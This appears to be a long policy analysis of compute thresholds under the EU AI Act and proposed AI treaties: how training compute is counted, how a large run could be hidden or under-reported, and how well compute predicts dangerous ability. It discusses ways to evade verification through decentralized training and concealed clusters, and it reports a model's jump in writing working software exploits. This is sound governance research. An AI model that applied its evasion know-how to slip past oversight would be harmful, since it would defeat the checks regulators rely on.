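Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning data written by other models. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities whose compute counts toward the total. Recitals are the explanatory text before the articles of an EU law, and they guide the interpretation of those articles.

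Erben and colleagues acknowledge this recital but recommend leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They argue that such data resembles a collection of human writing because it has value apart from any one model. An auditor may also be unable to tell which texts in a dataset are synthetic, or which model generated them. If this compute counted, a developer that generated its own data would have a higher total than one that bought the same data.

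In July 2025, the European Commission chose a compromise under which developers must count the forward passes that generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 non-public samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

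Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can make a large difference to the total. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on D tokens, all of them private synthetic data, generates the data with a model of the same size, and keeps one sample in ten. Generating 10D tokens takes 20ND operations and training takes another 6ND, for a total of 26ND, more than four times the training alone. If only a tenth of the training tokens were synthetic, the total would be 8ND.

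By making the dataset public, the developer could bring either total back to 6ND, although the chips would have done exactly the same work.

The Commission's rule is also hard to apply to data bought from another company, because the buyer may not know how many parameters the seller's model has or how many samples the seller discarded.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The European Commission leaves the compute used to train the teacher out of the new model's total, even if the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and the new model took only 10^24. The teacher's forward passes presumably do count under the rule for private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues also count a frozen teacher's forward passes when its outputs guide the training directly.

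In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training updates it based on how well the attempts score. The attempts depend on the model's current state, so they pass the study's second test. They also contribute to the model's capabilities, so the Commission's general rule appears to cover them. But the Commission leaves out the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts.

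The AI system AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move in self-play and only 10^11 to train on the result, so leaving out the self-play would cut the total by a factor of about 540. The European rules for general-purpose models would not cover AlphaGo Zero, but developers now use similar methods to train language models.

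Not every step after the main training run has such an effect. Tülu 405B is a version of Llama that the Allen Institute for AI trained further, partly on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on these pairs also requires forward passes by a frozen copy of the model. Erben and colleagues estimate that the whole step used about 5×10^20 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude less than Llama's original training.

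The study suggests that developers need not track in detail techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total compute. This would spare them a lot of work on steps like Tülu's. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which puts R1 at about that threshold.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

The European Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first long stage of training on general data. It counts anything the same developer later does to the model, even after release, as part of the same model, so further training adds to its compute total.

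If another company modifies the model, however, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This criterion is indicative, so the Commission can still judge individual cases. It made the limit relative because the same additional training data requires more compute in a larger model.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore use 1.2×10^25 FLOP to modify the model without meeting the one-third criterion, although training a new model from scratch with the same amount would exceed the threshold for systemic risk.

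If the company cannot find out or estimate the original total, it has to use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk this is 3.3×10^24, about a quarter of the limit that would apply if the company knew Llama's total.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), also a study for the JRC, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues conclude that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one. They suggest measuring how much the model's behavior has changed, or predicting that change from quantities such as compute. Either approach needs a threshold, which they leave to policymakers to choose.

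The Commission changed its rules while drafting them. Under the spring 2025 draft, a developer that modified its own model using more than a third of the original compute would have created a new model, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The final version treats such work as an extension of the existing model. The Commission also raised the threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission had decided that several of the examples behind the lower figure were not representative because they were research models from non-commercial groups.

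In May 2026, the European Commission still offered only the July 2025 version of the guidelines on its website. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The 10^25 threshold remained in the consolidated text of July 2026. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with final authority.

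### Stable physics and legal choices

A multiplication on a chip is the same physical event in every country and every year, which is one attraction of compute as a treaty unit. But lawmakers have to decide which model an operation belongs to, and they can change their minds, as the Commission did in 2025. Nobody has to make a similar decision about the sulfur in a tonne of fuel, because all of it is inside the fuel.

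The table compares the size of these choices and how the Commission's guidelines deal with them.

| Choice | Largest total compared with smallest | The Commission's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Simple or detailed formula for Llama 3.1 405B | 1.07 times | Accepts either |
| Repeating the forward pass to save memory | up to 1.33 times | Leaves it out |
| Design or hardware estimate, average of 23 models | 1.4 times | Accepts either, with a 30 percent margin |
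| Private synthetic data, one sample in ten kept | 4.3 times | Counts it |
| Ten merged models of equal size | 10 times | Adds them up |
| One-bit network, by operations or by energy | 38 times | Counts all floating-point operations equally |
| Self-play in AlphaGo Zero | about 540 times | Appears to count it |

The first three differences are small for a threshold set in factors of ten. A factor of 1.4 covers about a seventh of the distance from 10^25 to 10^26 on a logarithmic scale. If the compute used for notable models grows fourfold a year, that factor equals about three months of growth. Erben and colleagues similarly note that an error could turn a run of 2×10^25 FLOP into one of 4×10^25 without bringing it near the next order of magnitude.

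The last three differences could change a model's compute count by an order of magnitude or more. An agreed rule removes most of this ambiguity, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, as START I's counting rules were. The parties to a compute treaty would need similar rules and would need to update them often, because new training methods could emerge in less than a year, according to Erben and colleagues.

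Small errors would matter more under a treaty cap, because developers would have a reason to train up to the limit, and many runs could fall within 30 percent of it. The treaty could reduce disputes by requiring one formula, such as 6ND with a fixed list of additions, even where a more detailed count would be more accurate.

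## Whether a large training run can be hidden or under-reported

Supporters of compute thresholds often say that training compute is hard to fake. A developer could fake it by under-reporting a run's compute or by not declaring the run. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems under the AI Act, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) does the same for treaties. A treaty has to deal with both, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are less likely to notice. At present a very large data center is hard to hide, but outsiders can't measure what it has computed without its owner's help.

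Inspectors could examine ship fuel and reentry vehicles directly, but the operations in a training run are over by the time anyone checks them, and only records and the finished model remain. The model's files show how many parameters it has but not how many tokens the developer trained it on, and the simple counting formula needs both. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also estimate compute from a model's test scores, because more compute generally produces better scores. This might help with spot checks, but a high score from a small declared run may only mean that the developer has good methods.

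### Checking a declared figure

A regulator can start by comparing the developer's two estimates, one from the model's design and one from the chips. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false report. A regulator who acted only on gaps that large would accept an estimate that was five times too low. The larger weakness is that both estimates come from the developer, so the comparison is mainly useful for catching mistakes. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect fraud, and that doing so would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

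Electricity use provides a third estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a power draw of about 10 megawatts for a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 31 gigawatt-hours. An inspector could estimate the chip-hours from the electricity bill, but the threefold uncertainty about utilization would remain. The bill also doesn't show whether the chips were training a model, running one or simulating the climate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm. The AI Act already requires developers to document their known or estimated energy use, and the Commission can request the documents.

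Developers who rent their chips also leave records with a cloud company, which already tracks for billing which chips a customer used, for how long and on what kind of network. A customer who rented tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for three months probably trained a large model. The records give an upper limit on the run's compute, since some of the time may have gone to other work. Software can help tell training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work.

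The EU would have trouble using these records, because about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe. The records are also less independent when the company training the model owns the data center. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. Ansari writes that the European, American and British approaches all currently rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

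Researchers have proposed stronger checks. In one, a developer would save copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training, and an inspector would repeat the training between a few of these copies to see whether the results matched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) combines this with "compute accounting". The operator of a data center would declare every job its chips had done, inspectors would check a sample, and the operator would then show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. The inspectors would have to repeat the work in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which the parties would first have to build.

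The acceptable amount of unexplained chip time depends on the threshold. A cluster of 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used for Llama, provides about 35 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the operator could account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 5 percent would be enough for about 2.5×10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. That is a quarter of the European threshold, but two and a half times the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

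### Logging on the chip

The most direct solution would be for each chip to securely record its work. The H100 already contains counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's firmware can access them. A treaty would need a counter that the chip's owner could not alter without leaving traces, and a secret key inside the chip to sign the record. It would also need rules to avoid counting the same work twice when thousands of chips share a job.

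None of this was ready when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, and in April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms that need research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. The second stage takes so long because owners have to replace the chips they already use.

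Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner. Baker and colleagues describe taps that would record data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure quantities such as power use. Inspectors could add some versions to existing data centers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one such device, a secure processor attached to the AI chip, in less than two years. Ansari argues that these devices don't have to be impossible to break. A state with a specialized laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. A flaw inserted during manufacturing would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run.

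### Finding an undeclared run

Checks on declared runs can't detect a run in a data center that inspectors don't know exists. One remedy is a register of large clusters, which the revoked Executive Order 14110 would have supported. Private researchers have done part of the work. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, has identified the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it covered only large sites. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips to the company that owned them.

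Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s working together at 40 percent utilization could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. The missing chips are very unlikely to be in one place, but an incomplete register could leave out that much computing capacity.

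A register of clusters doesn't show who is renting them, so some proposals would make cloud companies identify their large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 included such a rule for foreign customers. Ansari considers a broader scheme feasible in the near term, since a single company can check identities fairly easily. Combining information from several companies is harder. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, objected that a threshold applied to each facility separately could miss a run that used several. To close this gap, cloud companies would have to share customer data, which raises privacy problems and requires cooperation between countries.

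Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. This is practical for new chips because so few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry could follow each chip from the factory to a known data center. Export controls already restrict where some chips can go, but a full registry is still a proposal.

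A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on keeping the chip's key secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

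Tracking works much less well for the millions of chips that companies have already sold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that governments may refuse to declare chips in military data centers. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites today, since this requires no new technology, but the count wouldn't show whether there are undeclared sites.

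Remote sensing can find some of those other sites. A building that holds 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs large cooling equipment, though the chips fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only about 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of large ones stands out. The researcher Joshua Clymer built software that looks for data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size.

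Smaller clusters are harder to find. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. There are also more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records would not easily identify a 100-chip cluster, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power.

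Any of the engineers, technicians and suppliers that a large training run needs could report it, even if satellites miss it. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers breaches of the AI Act. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence to be among the few approaches that are ready to use. How well whistleblower programs would work is hard to predict, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A treaty would also have to protect whistleblowers from their own government, which is much harder than protecting an employee from a company.

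### Training spread over many sites

Most of these methods work best when a large run takes place in one large building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways this could change. A developer could spread one run over several clusters (distributed training), or many participants could contribute their own computers (decentralized training). Kryś and colleagues expect both to make training harder to detect and stop, although they think export controls would remain useful.

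A distributed run can still use very large sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Satellites could easily find each of the dozen sites, but inspectors would need records from every site to establish that all of them had worked on the same model.

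Decentralized training is a greater problem for detection because there may be no large site to find. It is harder to do, since the computers have to exchange updates over ordinary internet connections, but newer methods let them do so much less often. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest such runs used 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than the largest models of the time. The compute used in these projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because it would require an enormous number of computers.

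That forecast is reassuring for a rule aimed at the most advanced models, but much less so for a low, fixed ceiling. A run of 6×10^23 FLOP is already more than half of 10^24. Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network it had found, Templar, was running at 9×10^17 FLOP per second. At that speed it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days and 10^25 in a little over four months. A volunteer network as large as Folding@home, which simulated proteins on people's spare computers, could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

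These projects recruit participants and publish their results, so a regulator could find them by reading their websites. A covert version would need many participants to keep quiet, or one owner with many small sites. Spreading a run over many places also wastes some compute. Epoch AI estimates that a run on 10,000 separate nodes might need six times as many operations for the same performance. But the extra operations wouldn't prevent a violation if the treaty's limit is far below what the available computers can do.

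Algorithmic progress adds to the problem by reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. If governments lowered the threshold to keep covering that capability, they would have to find smaller clusters, which would be harder even though counting the compute would not be.

### How the recent assessments differ

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are among the more optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they conclude that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and decentralized training that works almost as well as training in one place. Their plan would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centers, including small ones, and create a jointly verified data center.

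Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a narrower problem, the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle give separate evidence of compliance. The three that rely on people could give some assurance soon, but the three that rely on hardware can probably be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress. They also doubt that any system could prevent violations indefinitely as chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread.

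Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could probably monitor known chips and track new ones, even under a low threshold. They are more worried about hidden chips, and expect the search for those to fail first. Sites with 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if no one deliberately conceals them, but inspectors could not fully rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000. The lower limit rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

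Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most pessimistic about waiting. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, but Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread and training needs less compute. Some of these changes would be difficult or almost impossible to reverse, and governments might not realize they had waited too long.

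These assessments disagree more about how much time is left than about the state of the technology. Harack and colleagues' five years would end in 2030 if the work had begun when they published. Counted from April 2026, Ansari's estimates suggest that on-chip mechanisms would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. Governments could require such mechanisms while chip manufacturing remains concentrated, which Ansari estimates may last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. So the hardware might arrive in time, but only if the work starts soon and goes well.

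They also differ on how far inspectors' access can replace verification technology. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of development, yet they think states could verify many agreements soon if they let inspectors into their data centers. This is plausible for known sites, but access helps less with hidden ones. And if a government refused to open its military data centers, other states couldn't tell from the refusal whether it had anything to hide.

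### The size of run that inspectors could find

The table shows how visible a site is and how long its chips would take to complete a given run. The times assume H100s at 40 percent utilization. The visibility ratings come from Koopmanschap and Barten and apply to sites that nobody has tried to conceal.

| H100 chips | Power | Visibility from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
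|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | High | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to distinguish | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive signs | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, a developer would need about 8,000 H100s, a cluster close to the size that satellites can find. A run of 10^25 would need about 800, and one of 10^24 only about 80. So the claim that a large run is hard to hide holds fairly well at 10^26 and above, but is weak at 10^25 and wrong at 10^24. Newer chips perform more operations for the same power, which makes runs of every size easier to hide.

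Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a ceiling on training compute. Two set it at 10^27 FLOP, which would take even 100,000 H100s about ten months. The other two set it at 10^25 and 10^24. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, which has the lowest ceiling, would also require monitoring of clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s. The two limits are consistent, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But inspectors could not find such small clusters from outside, so the treaty would depend almost entirely on tracking chips.

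Even for the largest sites, satellites show only that the capacity exists. Another government could estimate the most compute a run there might have used from the site's size and how long it has operated. To learn whether the run took place, it would need access to the owner's records, staff or chips. New START's covers kept warhead designs secret during inspections, but data centers will have no reliable equivalent until the hardware methods mature. Barnett describes a last resort that doesn't depend on those methods: states switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Inspectors wouldn't need to measure any computation, but the owners would lose the chips' permitted uses too.

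## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

Among models of the same period, training compute is a good guide to prediction error, a fairly good guide to general ability, and a much less reliable guide to any one dangerous ability. The harm such an ability causes depends largely on who can use the model and how well the targets can defend themselves, both of which are unrelated to training compute.

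### From compute to prediction error

A language model's prediction error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. To find a scaling law, researchers train models with different amounts of compute, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

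L = h + c / C^γ

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant h is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants c and γ determine how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

As an invented example, suppose h is 1.70, γ is 0.15, and a run of 10^24 FLOP leaves a further 0.24 of error. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that further error by 10^-0.15, or about 0.71, so it falls to 0.17 at 10^25 FLOP and 0.12 at 10^26. The total loss falls from 1.94 to 1.87 to 1.82. Increasing compute a hundredfold therefore halves the error that compute can remove but lowers the total loss by only 6 percent.

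Another common version of the scaling law has separate terms for the number of parameters and training tokens. In that version, two runs with the same compute can end with different losses, for example if one developer trains a very large model on too little text. The constants also depend on the training method, so one developer's curve may be wrong for another's models.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, accepts that scaling laws have some success in predicting loss, but points out problems even with those predictions. Some results have been hard to replicate under slightly different assumptions, and many curves are fitted to fewer than 100 models. Small errors also grow when someone extends a curve several orders of magnitude beyond the data, as a regulator may have to do when setting a threshold for runs larger than any so far.

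### From prediction error to general ability

A loss of 1.82 doesn't show whether a model can write a program or pass a chemistry exam. Ruan and colleagues looked for a measure of general ability in the test scores of 77 open models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way. The tests covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness, among other things.

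The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, so a model that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others. Adding two more combinations, which emphasized reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 percent.

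Within a model family, the general score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points. The logarithm of compute accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in the score. But the starting level and the number of points added differed between families. If a tenfold increase adds ten points in two families, and one family starts five points lower, its developer needs about 3.2 times as much compute to match the other. A compute threshold is the same for every developer, so it doesn't account for this difference.

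Hooker gives examples of small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent of the parameters, and Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. These examples are weaker evidence against compute as a predictor of capability than they seem, because a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. The smaller model in each pair is also newer, so part of its advantage comes from progress over time.

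*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that covers many more models. It uses about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new evaluations of models from 2022 to 2026. Models with similar training compute had very different scores, so the researchers estimated a ceiling instead of an average. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve meant to lie above 98 percent of the models at each amount of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling was 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on hard math problems and 42 percent on a set of difficult science questions.

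Zhang and colleagues then checked whether ceilings fitted to older models held for newer ones, using four periods up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent, but the math ceiling kept rising.

In the same study, using compute improved the prediction modestly. A flat ceiling that ignored compute missed the intended share of newer models by 3.6 percentage points on average, while the curve based on compute missed by 2.2. On a second measure, which penalizes a ceiling for being too high as well as too low, using compute reduced the error by about a fifth.

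A regulator needs to know the most that a model below the threshold could do, so a ceiling is more useful than an average. The rising math ceiling is a concern because exploiting software flaws is probably more like solving hard math problems, which also takes many steps of reasoning, than answering knowledge questions. But Zhang and colleagues mostly studied open-weight models on general benchmarks, so their results are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities in the leading closed models.

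### From general ability to one dangerous ability

Recent studies disagree about how well scaling laws predict performance on individual tests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy rises predictably with training compute, following a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few. Across 66 tasks, the usual S-shaped scaling laws' predictions of a model's accuracy were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, compared with 1.99 for a neural network that learned from earlier results.

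An average error of 3.56 points is small, so the two studies are not far apart on most tasks. The regulator's difficulty is that a dangerous ability may be one of the exceptions, and nobody can be sure in advance. Hooker notes that code generation has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been far more erratic.

Some sudden jumps come from the way researchers measure success. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 32 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack in about 3 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it completes 19 percent, and at 99 percent, it completes 72 percent. The model has improved gradually at each step, but someone who counts only completed attacks sees it go from almost useless to dangerous. Heim and Koessler note that a more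 gradual measure could help predict such jumps, but that the right one is hard to find.

Scores on other tests often predict a model's capabilities better than compute does. Ruan and colleagues used the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5 on simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Programming ability mattered most. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that this approach predicted performance on complex tasks more accurately than scaling laws based on compute or parameter counts. The disadvantage is that a regulator needs a trained model to test.

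### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

Hooker argues more broadly that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Better data, better training methods, and techniques used after the main training run can all make a model more capable without more compute. Some known harms also occur far below the legal thresholds. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, but models trained with much less than 10^25 FLOP already do both. Hooker adds that none of the policies explains why its threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

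Hooker contrasts compute limits with medical cutoffs, such as those for diagnosing diabetes or giving extra care to newborns with low birth weight. These cutoffs have lasted because the distributions behind them are stable. The distribution of birth weights, for example, hardly changes from year to year. The distribution of compute among AI models is very uneven and changes quickly, so a fixed cutoff is likely to end up too high or too low.

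Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold used as a first filter doesn't have to mark the point where danger begins. They compare it to ecological risk assessments in which the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and only then examines the risk in detail. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The user count is an easy way to decide which platforms to examine, even though platforms don't suddenly become harmful at that size.

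A compute threshold that only decides which models to test can tolerate large errors. Suppose the most efficient developer needs a fifth as much compute as the least efficient one to reach the same ability. Then a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP could match another trained with 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 would miss the more efficient model, but neither developer could get close to that ability with 10^22 FLOP. The regulator could catch both models by lowering the threshold to 2×10^24 FLOP, but would then have to test more harmless ones.

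Evidence from Ruan and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues supports this use of compute, at least for general ability in models of the same period. Hooker's evidence shows that no particular amount of compute marks the start of danger and that any limit will need revision, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose model trained with 10^22 FLOP is likely to be as dangerous as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in the same year.

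However, the reply works only if a closer examination follows the filter. A treaty ceiling such as the proposed 10^24 FLOP has no such second stage, so Hooker's objection applies to it much more strongly. Even a good second stage can't catch a dangerous model that the filter misses.

### Biological models

Specialized biological models are the clearest example of what a general threshold would miss. They learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and they usually need much less compute than large language models. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, used six times Executive Order 14110's special threshold of 10^23 operations. Its 6×10^23 operations are only 6 percent of the European threshold and 0.6 percent of the order's general threshold. A cluster of 100 H100 chips, too small to identify from outside, could do that much computation in about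 six months at 40 percent utilization.

Many other biological models were within a factor of ten of the lower threshold in 2024, but the models above it did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. Hooker concludes that the government may have set the number too low. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Hooker's example is Galactica-120B, which can work with biological sequences but probably would not have counted as a biological model.

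Text and protein models have different scaling curves, so the same number of operations can produce very different abilities. Heim and Koessler limit their argument to general-purpose models and accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, which other regulations would partly address. This division is sensible for a national law that sits alongside many others, but a treaty meant to prevent AI from helping with biological weapons would need its own rules for specialized models.

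General models can now do some of the same work. The AI company Anthropic reports on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. A general threshold can cover a large model like this. But a user could combine a general model with a small biological one, and Hooker notes that the rules are unclear about whether to add up the compute of models that work together.

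### Claude Mythos Preview

The jump in hacking ability in 2026 tests compute as a predictor in the opposite case, a very large general-purpose model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for the Firefox browser. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

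Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a single score. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model can write exploits. On this score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

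The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in model credits for finding such flaws. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

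It is hard to tell whether training compute would have predicted the jump in exploit writing, because the forum post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable figure for the model's training compute. Another forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, roughly estimates what was possible with the hardware a leading company might have had in late 2025. If 200,000 H100s ran for three months at 40 percent utilization, using 8-bit numbers, they would perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. The real figure could be quite different.

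A run of about 10^27 FLOP would have been roughly on the long-term compute trend, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, so someone who knew only the compute would have expected an ordinary improvement. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which is a factor of 2.6 in seven months. For compute alone to explain the whole lead, the run would have had to be at least 2.6 times as large as the trend predicted, and probably larger, because better methods also contribute to the trend in ability. The available estimates are too rough to show whether it was that large.

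The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos fit the trend, given its size and the time that had passed. On this view, the surprise was that developers could again make their models much larger. If that is right, compute would have given useful warning of a jump in general ability.

Mythos Preview's jump in general capability may explain much of its jump in cyber capability. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by a commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the model scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend on a combined index of general benchmarks. The trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the lead was about five months, well within Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity. A forecaster who had seen the general scores might therefore have expected a lead of about that size in cybersecurity, but would have found it much harder to predict that the number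 of working exploits would rise from two to 181.

Part of the jump also depended on how people measured it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but *How good is Mythos?* notes that Opus 4.6 had already finished 28 of the 32 steps in its best of ten attempts.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have flagged this model for testing, unless the estimate of its training compute is more than ten times too high. It would also have flagged Grok 4, which had the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Only the tests could show how good each model was at writing exploits.

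### From ability to harm

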